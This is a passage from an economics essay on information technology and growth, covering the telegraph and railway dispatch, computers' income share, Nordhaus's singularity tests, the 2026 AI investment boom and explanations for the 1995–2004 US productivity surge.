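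The wheat study is also weaker evidence about the cable. More than 20 years separate its two periods, and Ejrnæs and Persson attribute part of the improvement to the growing business press. Steinwender objects that a gap in the price data around 1866 makes it hard to separate the cable's effect from other trends.

### Two trains on one track

Some of the effort to get prices quickly may have been wasted from society's point of view. A trader in Buffalo who learns the New York wheat price before anybody else can profit from it, but Nonnenmacher points out that the profit may come at other traders' expense. In the cotton study, however, news did more than move profit between traders, because it changed how much cotton merchants shipped.

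In *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management* (1992), the economic historian Alexander Field found it unclear how much growth came from sending prices by wire instead of by rail. He was more confident that firms had saved capital by using the telegraph to control their operations closely. Cheaper share trading led people to trade more, so brokers and exchanges used more resources overall. In *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade* (1998), Field judged the social return on using the telegraph for share trading unlikely to come close to the return from logistical control.

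Railways are the clearest example. Most American lines had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions could pass only at sidings. Suppose two trains are due to pass at noon and the westbound one is two hours late. Without news, the eastbound crew cannot safely go on, because the other train could be anywhere on the track ahead, so they wait and the track goes unused. A dispatcher who gets telegraph reports from every station knows where the late train is and can order the eastbound train on to a siding further along. RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* describes how this let railways safely schedule more trains.

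The alternative was to build a second track. Nonnenmacher reports an estimate that double-tracking the American rail network in 1893 would have cost $957 million, compared with Western Union's book capitalisation of $123 million that year.

The $957 million is probably more than the telegraph saved. Without it, railways would have built second tracks only on busy routes and run fewer trains on quiet ones. They could also have signalled from towers with mechanical arms, as the French had done since the 1790s, though these were less reliable and carried fewer messages than the telegraph. If capital cost 6% a year, the full $957 million would have cost about $57 million annually. That is 0.4% of a national income of around $14 billion, a plausible figure for 1893. This is larger than the gain from the cotton cable but still a one-time rise in the level of output, spread over the 40 years after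 railways began dispatching by telegraph in 1851.

The railway case nevertheless matters for the bottleneck argument, because faster information relieved what looked like a physical limit. The track could already carry more trains, but railways could not run them safely without knowing where the other trains were. One way to recognise such a coordination constraint is to ask whether perfect information would ease it. Perfect information would let more trains run on the same track, but a ship would still need about ten days to cross the Atlantic, and an acre of land would grow little more cotton.

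Better coordination also runs out eventually. Once trains follow one another as closely as their brakes allow, the railway needs more track.

Other firms used the telegraph in a similar way. As Field argued in *Modern Business Enterprise as a Capital-Saving Innovation* (1987), the railway and the telegraph together made it worthwhile to hire more managers, who sped up production and the turnover of stock. The same buildings and inventories then supported more output. Refrigerated railway cars, introduced in 1874, let meatpackers slaughter cattle in Chicago and send the beef east for half the cost of sending live animals. The meat would spoil if delayed, so packers needed the telegraph to control shipments precisely.

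### Growth in Britain and the United States

Any effect on national growth is hard to find. Britain and the United States had both built extensive telegraph networks by 1870. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person grew by about 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1870 but only about 1.0% between 1870 and 1913, while the American rate rose from about 1.3% to 1.8%. Britain may have gained less from the telegraph because it had less distance to overcome. Recovery from the Civil War or the building of railways across the continent could also account for some of the American increase.

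These figures cannot rule out a modest benefit. If the telegraph, in all its uses, had raised output by 2% over 30 years, it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Nineteenth-century income estimates are not accurate enough to show such a difference.

Separating the telegraph's economic effect from the railway's is harder still. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate in *Railroads and Manufacturing* that American productivity would have been 25% lower without railways, while earlier studies put the loss at about 3%. Railways in the later nineteenth century relied on the telegraph to dispatch trains, so part of either figure also depends on the telegraph.

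There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the railways and the telegraph. Suppose railways alone would have raised output by 6%, the telegraph alone by 1%, and the two together by 10%. Removing the telegraph would then reduce the gain by 4 points and removing the railways would reduce it by 9, so the two losses add up to more than the whole gain. This happens whenever two technologies make each other more useful.

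Comparing the year before the Atlantic cable opened in July 1866 with the year after avoids most of this difficulty, because the ships were much the same. The difficulty remains in comparisons over several decades. Ejrnæs and Persson conclude that better information probably helped the wheat trade more than falling freight costs did. But Byron Lew and Bruce Cater, whose work Steinwender cites, argue that the telegraph itself lowered freight costs by helping shipowners fill their ships.

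## Computers in the United States since 1970

Books and telegrams each made up only about 0.1% of national income, so a fall in their price could not directly raise it much. Computers are a better test of whether bottlenecks hold back growth, because they became a far bigger business and their price fell much further.

The cost of a standard computation probably fell by about 35% a year from 1940 to 2014, after inflation, so that a dollar bought nearly 50 trillion times as much computing in 2014 as in 1940. These figures are based on *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), in which William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, says the cost fell by 53% a year. The 53% is probably the yearly growth in how much computing a dollar bought. A 53% yearly fall in cost would have made computing about a trillion trillion times cheaper, far more than the factor of "millions of billions" that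 Nordhaus gives elsewhere for all the progress since the human calculators of the nineteenth century.

Jones describes a hundred-million-fold gain from the best machines of the early 1970s to a desktop today, which implies a similar pace, about 45% a year for 50 years.

### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Nordhaus thought this was almost as true thirty years later.

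In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that computers, however visible, were too small a part of the country's capital to add much to economic growth. They used growth accounting, which estimates an input's contribution to growth by multiplying the growth in its quantity by the share of income it earns.

According to Nordhaus's figures, computers made up only 0.7% of the value of private fixed assets, which include houses, factories and machinery, in 1990. Computers earn more than other assets of the same value because they become obsolete so fast. If a firm needs a 5% return on anything it owns, a $1,000 computer that loses 30% of its value in a year has to bring in $350, while $1,000 worth of a building that loses 3% has to bring in only $80. Private fixed assets were worth a little over twice GDP, so on these assumptions computers earned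 roughly half a percent of GDP. If their quantity grew by 25% a year, they added a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

This is the same explanation as for books and telegrams, and it does not require a bottleneck. But it does not explain why computers were still such a small part of the economy after computing power had multiplied so many times over two decades.

### Computers' share of income

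Jones and Tonetti show how much of American business income goes to the owners of information technology. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to about 3.0%, even as the quantity of computing kept growing enormously. (The series must include more than computers proper, since businesses spent only about half a percent of GDP on those in 2023.)

When an input gets cheaper and its share of income falls, the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs (σ) is probably below 1. An office that needs a thousand calculations for its payroll won't run two thousand when the price halves. It spends the savings on something else, perhaps the clerks who deal with mistakes.

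Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, give a formula that links the share to σ. In simplified form it is

change in ln(s / (1 − s)) = (σ − 1) × ln(k)

where s is computers' share of income and k is the number of times cheaper they became relative to other inputs. The fall from 4.3% to 3.0% makes the left side −0.37. If computers became ten times cheaper, which takes about 22 years at 10% a year, σ comes out at 0.84. If they became a hundred times cheaper, it is 0.92.

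Both values are below 1 but far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. If σ were 0.3, a tenfold fall in price would have cut the share from 4.3% to 0.9%. The difference could be explained if computers kept taking over tasks from people, such as booking flights. The 0.84 would then be higher than the σ between the tasks themselves. New uses would also explain how the share could rise in the late 1990s while prices were falling.

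Nordhaus made a similar calculation using the value of the capital stock instead of income. For each kind of equipment, he compared the change in its share of all private fixed assets with the change in its relative price:

| Implied σ | 1965–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| All information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
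| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

He concludes that information capital has generally been a good substitute for other inputs, although equipment may have stopped being one after 2000. This fits poorly with the bottleneck explanation, because the estimates are highest in the decades when Solow was puzzled. But the method attributes every change in share to price. Many firms bought their first computer between 1965 and 1989, and they would probably have bought some even if prices had stayed the same, so the early estimates are probably too high.

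Software fits the bottleneck explanation less well. Its estimate stayed above 1 after 2000, and Bontadini and colleagues report that the income share of software-related assets has been rising. If firms now spend on software some of what they used to spend on machines, the fall in hardware's share overstates the decline in information technology's total share.

There are other reasons for caution. The share peaked at the top of the dot-com boom, when firms bought a lot of equipment they turned out not to need. Firms also increasingly rent computing from cloud companies, and national accounts treat much of this rent as a running cost rather than as income from capital. The cloud companies' own servers still count, so this probably distorts the figures for single industries more than the national total. Bontadini and colleagues add that firms have to reorganise before they can use new technology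 well. Until they do, the share understates how far they will eventually switch to it.

If official statistics understate how fast computing became cheaper, σ is closer to 1 than the calculation suggests, but still below it.

### Has the AI boom reversed the decline?

Jones and Tonetti's source for the share dates from 2024, before most of the boom in building AI data centres. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had taken in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. This figure covers worldwide sales, not the income that computers earn for American businesses, but it is a reason to check whether the share is still falling.

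American businesses increased their spending on computers and peripherals from an annual rate of $155 billion at the end of 2023 to $384 billion in early 2026, according to official figures collected in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026). This spending rose from a little over 0.5% of GDP to about 1.2%. The figures include ordinary office computers, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

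The share of business income earned by all existing computers is published only after a long delay, but it can be roughly estimated from spending on new ones. Between the start of 2024 and March 2026, businesses spent about $200 billion more on computers than they would have at the rate of late 2023. If each dollar's worth of computers earns 35 cents a year, as in the earlier example, this adds about $70 billion, or 0.3% of business income, which would have raised the share from 3.0% to about 3.3%. If businesses kept buying at the rate of early 2026 until the stock of machines stopped growing, the share would settle at around 4.1%, just below its peak in 2000. Purchases have grown since then, so the decline has probably ended, and a new peak is likely if the boom lasts.

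A new peak in the share would not show that σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, a higher price raises an input's share of income, so the bottleneck explanation also predicts a rising share while chips are scarce. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. In the Federal Reserve data, the export price of Korean memory chips rose by 28% between January 2025 and May 2026. It would be better evidence that σ is above 1 if the share kept rising after prices started to fall again.

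The price of AI computing may already be falling. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that American spending on it grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025 while computing capacity grew by over 200%. These rates imply that a unit of capacity became about 20% cheaper each year. At face value, such a large rise in spending as the price fell would put σ far above 1. But AI systems also became much more capable in those years, and companies were building for customers they expected to have later, so price explains only part of the growth.

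A lasting rise in computing's share of the economy as computing became cheaper could mean either that firms were substituting computing for other things or that computers were taking over more tasks from people. In both cases, further improvements in computers would raise growth more, because they would apply to a larger part of the economy.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but this does not show that AI has already sped up growth. GDP includes the cost of building a data centre whether or not it proves useful. Much of the equipment is also imported, and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter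 growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

Productivity would be better evidence. Soto and colleagues find that it has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but it already did before the boom. They see no large effect on the whole economy so far. One reason they suggest is that a firm whose programmers write code faster gains little if other steps cause the delay.

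### Nordhaus's two models

Nordhaus (2021; working paper 2015) asked what would have to be true for better computers to make growth accelerate without limit, which he calls a singularity. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between information and everything else. He considers what people buy separately from how firms produce it.

In the demand-side model, people buy information and handicrafts. Productivity grows at a rate h₁ in information and a slower rate h₂ in handicrafts. This is close to Baumol's model, except that σ can be above 1. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows each year by

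(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

Nordhaus gives an example in which σ is 1.25, productivity in information grows by 10% a year, and productivity in handicrafts does not grow. The ratio of information spending to handicraft spending grows by 2.5% a year, so information's share of spending rises from 2% to about 2.6% in a decade. This closely matches what he found for computers after 2000. Total consumption grows by 0.20% a year at the start and by 0.26% ten years later, and information takes more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Growth in total consumption can never exceed 10% a year, the rate of productivity growth in information. Nordhaus calls this favourable version of Baumol's effect "cost euphoria".

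To find out which version fits the United States, he compared changes in price and spending across as many as 90 categories of consumption since 1929. Categories that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share, as Baumol expected. Pooling all periods, he estimated that a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share of spending. The pattern reversed between 1990 and 2013, although this could easily be due to chance.

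In all, the shift in spending reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, enough to make consumption about 10% lower after a century than it would otherwise be. That loss matters, but it is far smaller than Baumol's formula implies, with growth nearly disappearing, because spending moved between fast and slow industries much less than his assumption of fixed proportions requires.

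Information goods were an exception to the general pattern. Nordhaus looked at six categories, including internet access, telephones and computers, whose prices fell steadily while their combined share of spending rose in every period he examined. Between 1990 and 2012, the price of information equipment fell by about 21% a year relative to other goods, and its share of spending grew by nearly 5% a year. Nordhaus found no consistent evidence that σ was above 1 across the six categories, although the combined figures look like cost euphoria. The shares of three categories fell, including video and photographic equipment. The largest rise was in internet access, which hardly any household had in 1990, and a product that people are buying for the first time gains share whatever happens to its price.

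The supply-side model allows much faster growth. Firms make a single product from labour and information capital. Labour is fixed, each unit of capital becomes more productive at a rate h per year, and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output in more capital.

If σ is below 1, capital's share of income falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, and in the end labour hardly affects output at all. Growth is then

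growth = h + i × c × e^(ht) − d

where i is the fraction of output that goes into investment, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and c is a constant. The term c × e^(ht) is the output from each unit of capital, which never stops rising. The economy therefore adds to its capital faster every year, and the extra capital produces still more output to invest. Demand alone cannot cause this, because the demand-side model contains no capital that helps to make more of itself.

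Nordhaus simulated the case where σ is 1.25 and h is 10%. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. By year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

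The simulation treats all capital as information capital, but factories, power lines and buildings improve far more slowly than chips. Nordhaus notes that the singularity arrives much later when effective capital grows more slowly.

### Six tests

Nordhaus then checked whether the American economy showed the signs the supply-side model predicts. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, so he used that level to estimate how far away a singularity might be.

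| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
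| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly between 1960 and 2012 | Negative |
| Information is a growing part of all capital | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No general acceleration in industries that use computers | Negative |

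He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

The value of σ matters most, since the model produces a singularity only if σ is above 1. Nordhaus estimates σ at 1.08 when he assumes that technology improves capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 when he allows it to improve one faster than the other. His model of the singularity assumes that capital improves faster, so the lower estimate seems more relevant. It is also the one that fits the bottleneck explanation.

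Both positive results are weak. Capital's measured share includes depreciation, rent on housing and part of the earnings of the self-employed, so it may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers. Most of the rise in information capital's share came before 1990, by which time it had reached 9.1%. Computers' own share of the capital stock fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012.

The dates are less reliable than the signs because Nordhaus got them by extending past trends, while in his own simulation the acceleration comes late and suddenly. If the model were right, extending a steady trend would overestimate the time left and miss any jump that came when machines replaced the last human worker in an activity. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, also objected that Nordhaus had relied on fairly few years of data and strong assumptions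 about how technology changes.

If official statistics understate how much computers have improved, the missing productivity should show up in the industries that buy them. For example, airlines that buy computers much better than the statistics record will carry more passengers with what look like the same inputs, so their measured TFP will jump. Nordhaus found no general jump of this kind among American industries between 1987 and 2014. The one large exception was the industry that makes computers and electronics. Its TFP grew by 7.6% a year, though growth slowed from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

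This check cannot detect measurement errors in what consumers buy. Nordhaus puts consumer purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP and supposes, as an extreme case, that statistics understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. The 2017 revision gives the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times as much and a quarter of all measured TFP growth in 2000–14. An error of that size would still be far too small to imply a singularity, but it is too large to dismiss as he does.

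The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests and adds other indicators. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because that ratio might eventually fall during a singularity, as each machine produced more. In July 2026 the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation, and productivity growth showed no break from recent levels.

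It did find "strong evidence" in capital's share of income and in the share of software and research in business assets. But the lab compares recent values with a range centred on the trend's level in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can eventually earn that rating. In its notes on both measures, the lab describes a continued upward trend and does not mention any acceleration.

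## The productivity surge of 1995 to 2004

Between 1995 and 2004, output per hour in American business grew about twice as fast as in the two decades before or the decade after. This surge is the strongest evidence against the view that information technology does not affect growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* divides growth in output per hour outside farming into three sources, in percentage points a year:

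| | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| More capital per hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TFP | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The surge's exact dates vary between studies. Yearly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* average 2.9% for 1995–2004 and 1.4% for 2005–18. Even at its height, the surge did little more than return productivity growth to its 1948–73 rate.

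Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, estimate that output per hour grew 1.50% a year in 1978–95, 3.26% in 1995–2004 and 1.44% in 2004–14. The nine faster years left output per hour about 17% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then fell back to about its old rate, so on these figures the surge was a level effect, like the light bulb's. It was far larger than the Atlantic cable's effect on the cotton trade, which was worth at most 0.3% of national income.

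### Making computers and using them

Information technology (IT) can raise output per hour in two direct ways. Companies that produce computers, software and communications equipment make better products with the same workers and materials, which counts as TFP growth in their own industry. Companies that buy these products give each worker more equipment, which counts as capital.

In an early estimate from 2000, summarised by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that productivity growth rose by 1.04 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–99. They attributed 0.45 points to greater use of IT, 0.37 to more efficient production of IT, and 0.30 to greater efficiency in the rest of the economy, while other factors subtracted 0.10.

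Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, extended the calculation to 2006. The contributions are again in percentage points a year:

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| Using IT | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TFP in all other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

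In the late 1990s, IT more than accounted for the acceleration. Chip-making was a small industry, but chips improved so fast that semiconductors alone contributed 0.45 percentage points. After 2000, IT's contribution fell by 0.72 points and TFP growth in other industries rose by 0.81 points.

Oliner and colleagues credit IT with roughly two-thirds of the rise in growth from 1995 to 2006, though the figures in their table give a little under three-fifths. The contrast between the two halves of that period is probably less sharp than it looked in 2007, since growth in the later official figures averages about 2.8% a year in both 1996–2000 and 2001–06.

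Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh made separate estimates using a broader measure of output that includes the services people get from their own homes and from durable goods such as cars. According to Oliner and colleagues, the results are much the same. IT explains most of the acceleration in the late 1990s. It contributes less after 2000, but other gains more than make up the difference. Ordinary capital contributes more under the broader measure because that capital includes houses and durable goods, which were growing quickly.

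Wholesale and retail trade produced an important part of the gains outside the IT industry. Companies reorganised the whole chain from factory to shop to hold less stock, waste less and employ fewer people. Walmart's supply-chain system is the best-known example. Growth accounting counts the computers in such a system as capital but mostly leaves out the work of designing it, so the benefit of a better design shows up as TFP in retailing. IT may therefore have contributed substantially to some of the "other" gains in the table.

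Some of the productivity gains after 2000 probably had little to do with IT. Industries that had invested more in IT had faster productivity growth in the 1990s, but Oliner and colleagues found no such link after 2000. They did find that the industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains in the next few years. Companies in trouble were cutting costs, and the gains from cuts such as dismissing surplus managers can't be repeated.

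### Four explanations for the end

The surge ended before the financial crisis. Output per hour grew 2.9% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that the combined contribution of making and using IT to this growth fell to 0.64 percentage points a year in 2004–12, slightly less than before 1995. Part of this drop occurred because factories moved abroad. By 2012 the share of American business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips was more than 70% below its 2000 peak.

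Economists have offered four main explanations for the slowdown, and each makes at least one prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Its own prediction |
|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Industries grow more slowly when their suppliers improve unevenly, and growth takes off once the slow suppliers catch up |
| Delay | Companies spend heavily on reorganising while growth is slow, and a second surge follows without any new breakthrough |
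| Mismeasurement | Output kept growing at the old pace, and the statistics miss most of it where digital products matter most |
| One-time gains | Growth returns to its old rate, mainly because the industries that gained most slow down, and the extra output remains |

Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists another possible explanation, that a few companies capture the benefits of new technology and everyone wastes resources fighting over those benefits. Some research finds that leading companies kept improving while the rest fell behind. But this explanation also needs a reason why other companies became worse at copying the leaders around 2004.

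### Suppliers that improve unevenly

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue that an industry needs all its main inputs to improve before it can make a better product. In one of their examples, engine-management software and safety sensors improved quickly, but carmakers could not mass-produce fully electric cars until lithium-ion batteries replaced older types that stored far less energy.

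This mechanism differs from Baumol's. In the model, companies combine their inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so an input that improves slowly does not take up a growing share of costs. It holds back innovation instead, because an industry's chance of making its next improvement depends on how advanced its inputs are, and a very advanced input only partly makes up for a backward one.

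To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues measured the TFP growth of 462 American manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance of that growth, which measures how unevenly the suppliers improved. Suppliers that sold more to the industry counted for more. The main estimate is

TFP growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average growth − 0.74 × variance of suppliers' growth

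plus a term for each period. Suppose an industry buys equal amounts from two suppliers. If both improve by 10% in five years, the variance is zero. If one improves by 20% and the other not at all, the average is still 10% but the variance is 0.01, and the industry's own TFP grows by about 0.7 percentage points less over the five years.

The estimate stays negative when Acemoglu and colleagues weight industries by sales, allow each industry its own trend or add 42 industries outside manufacturing. A technological shock that hit suppliers and customers at once could produce a misleading correlation, so they used the progress of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain as an instrument for the progress of American suppliers, and got almost the same estimate. Unevenness among suppliers in the next five years does not predict slower growth now, which also supports their interpretation.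 Similarly, they found that fields that draw on unevenly advancing areas of technology produce fewer patents.

The unevenness of progress across manufacturing roughly tripled between the early 1970s and the 2000s, largely because of computers and electronics. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5% in 1997–2007, instead of 3.3%, if unevenness had stayed at its 1977–87 level. These figures appear to be for five years, or roughly 1.3% and 0.7% a year. The published paper inconsistently describes growth as slightly faster than in the previous two decades in its introduction and as slowing mildly in its results section.

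The equation also implies that further progress by the fastest suppliers can hurt their customers. Progress by a supplier raises the average, which helps its customers, but if that supplier is already ahead, it also raises the variance, which hurts them. With the estimates above, the harm outweighs the help once a supplier's five-year growth is more than about 54 percentage points above the average. Computer and electronics makers were close to that point in the 1990s, with TFP growth of 11% a year. But in the model itself, a better input always helps, so the straight-line estimate probably exaggerates the damage from very fast progress, and the fastest industries matter most for the counterfactual.

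Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object that the manufacturing data differ greatly from other productivity data and show neither the mid-1990s acceleration nor the slowdown a decade later. When they repeated the analysis with data that are more reliable but cover fewer, broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. Broader categories may hide some real bottlenecks because they average fast and slow suppliers together, but the original finding needs more evidence because its sign changes with the data.

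The timing also fits the bottleneck explanation poorly. Computers were pulling ahead of other industries fastest in the late 1990s, when bottlenecks of this kind should have been getting worse, but growth sped up. After 2004, IT prices fell more slowly on both official and corrected measures. If computers were no longer pulling ahead so fast, the drag on growth should have eased, but growth slowed. Uneven progress may well have held back some industries, such as surgical instruments and gas engines, which are high on the paper's list, but it does not explain why growth changed in 1995 and again in 2004.

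Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the three economists' "perhaps even rash" prediction that productivity will take off rapidly if the lagging industries catch up. Such a takeoff would be better evidence for their explanation than another regression on the same decades.

Baumol's version of the bottleneck explains the end of the surge less well. Between 1987 and 2013, services and other poorly measured industries grew by about 10 percentage points as a share of the economy. Their TFP barely grew, while TFP elsewhere grew about 2% a year, so by 2013 the shift should have reduced annual TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Byrne and colleagues estimate that about half of this shift came too early to help explain the slowdown after 2004. When they recalculated TFP with every industry's weight fixed at its 1987 level, growth hardly changed, partly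 because the economy also shifted towards industries with faster TFP growth within both groups. Most of the slowdown happened within industries, about two-thirds of which had slower TFP growth after 2004.

### Waiting for the reorganisation

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David suggested that computers had not yet raised productivity because such gains take time, as they had with electric motors. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one engine, through overhead shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could build lighter, single-storey factories with the machines arranged in the order of the work. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors still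 supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

The personal computer spread in the early 1980s and productivity accelerated in the mid-1990s, so a delay between adopting computers and benefiting from them explains the start of the surge quite well, but it doesn't explain the end as well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that a slowdown could still be part of the process. They argue that digital technologies make measured productivity follow a J-shaped curve, because companies first have to make investments that the statistics mostly miss.

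Suppose a distributor employs 100 people and has 10 of them spend two years redesigning the warehouse. The new design is a valuable asset, but the accounts do not count it as output, so output per worker appears to fall by 10%. Afterwards the 10 people return to their old jobs and the warehouse ships 15% more than it originally did, so measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90% to 115% of its original level. The statistics understate the company's progress during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

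This could explain the years after 2004 only if companies were making a great deal of hidden investment at the time, and the available estimates suggest they were not. Byrne and colleagues find that counting spending on training, organisation, branding and design as investment adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 and practically nothing in 2004–14. Oliner and colleagues also find weak investment of this kind after 2000, but they infer it from companies' spending on IT, so it was bound to look weak when that spending fell. Their estimates fit better with a J-curve within the surge itself, in which companies reorganised in the late 1990s and benefited over the next few years.

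The productivity surge of 1995–2004 may not be the last from computers. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, notes that the gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived in several waves. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel suggested in 2013 that productivity might be pausing between the age of the personal computer and that of mobile devices and constant connection. No second wave had appeared in the official figures by 2018, which counts against the idea, but not decisively, since electricity took about forty years.

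The same slow step can be a bottleneck over a few years and a short delay over several decades. In the warehouse, a computer can update the stock records instantly, but people still need two years to redesign the building and retrain the staff. The redesign is a bottleneck during those two years, but looks like a short delay over thirty. Acemoglu and colleagues describe uneven innovation as one reason a new technology may take so long to produce benefits. The useful distinction is between slow steps that the companies using the technology will finish given enough time and effort, such as a redesign, and those that need an invention from somebody else, as the electric car did.

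### Output that the statistics missed

The slowdown could be an illusion if statistics have failed to count the benefits of smartphones, social networks and free online services. In a 2017 paper, Syverson first calculates how much output would have to be missing. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American GDP in the third quarter of 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15%, higher. That is $8,400 per person, on top of any uncounted benefits people already enjoyed in 2004.

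The largest estimate Syverson found of the internet's uncounted value to consumers was about a third of this amount, and it relied on generous assumptions about what people's time online was worth. Most estimates were less than a tenth of it. For uncounted digital output to fill the whole gap, productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years.

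The slowdown also occurred in dozens of other countries, and Syverson found no relationship between its size and how much digital technology a country buys or makes. If uncounted digital output explained the slowdown, it should have been larger in the countries that buy or make more.

His remaining test uses national income, which should equal national output but comes from different records. If companies pay people to create products and then give those products away, income should exceed measured output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP after 2004. But the gap first appeared in 1998, during the surge, and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

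Byrne and colleagues corrected the official statistics directly and found that the statistics had understated growth more before 2004 than afterwards. The researchers think that price statistics for computers have become less accurate, but domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. If the statistics understated improvements in this equipment by 10 percentage points a year, they would have understated economic growth by 0.29 percentage points in the late 1990s and only 0.05 in 2014. Together, the corrections for equipment, software and hidden investment make the slowdown in output per hour about 0.3 points worse. Corrections for internet access, online shopping, foreign trade and shale drilling offset about 0.2 points of that.

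Business productivity statistics leave out most of the value of free services such as Facebook because people create it largely with their own leisure time, as they do when they play football with their children. This is reasonable for a measure of business productivity but would be wrong for a measure of well-being. By the best-known estimate, including this value would add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, a sixth of the slowdown.

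Mismeasurement looks like the weakest of the four explanations, because the slowdown was especially large in industries where output is relatively easy to measure, such as wholesale and retail trade and most manufacturing.

### Gains that come only once

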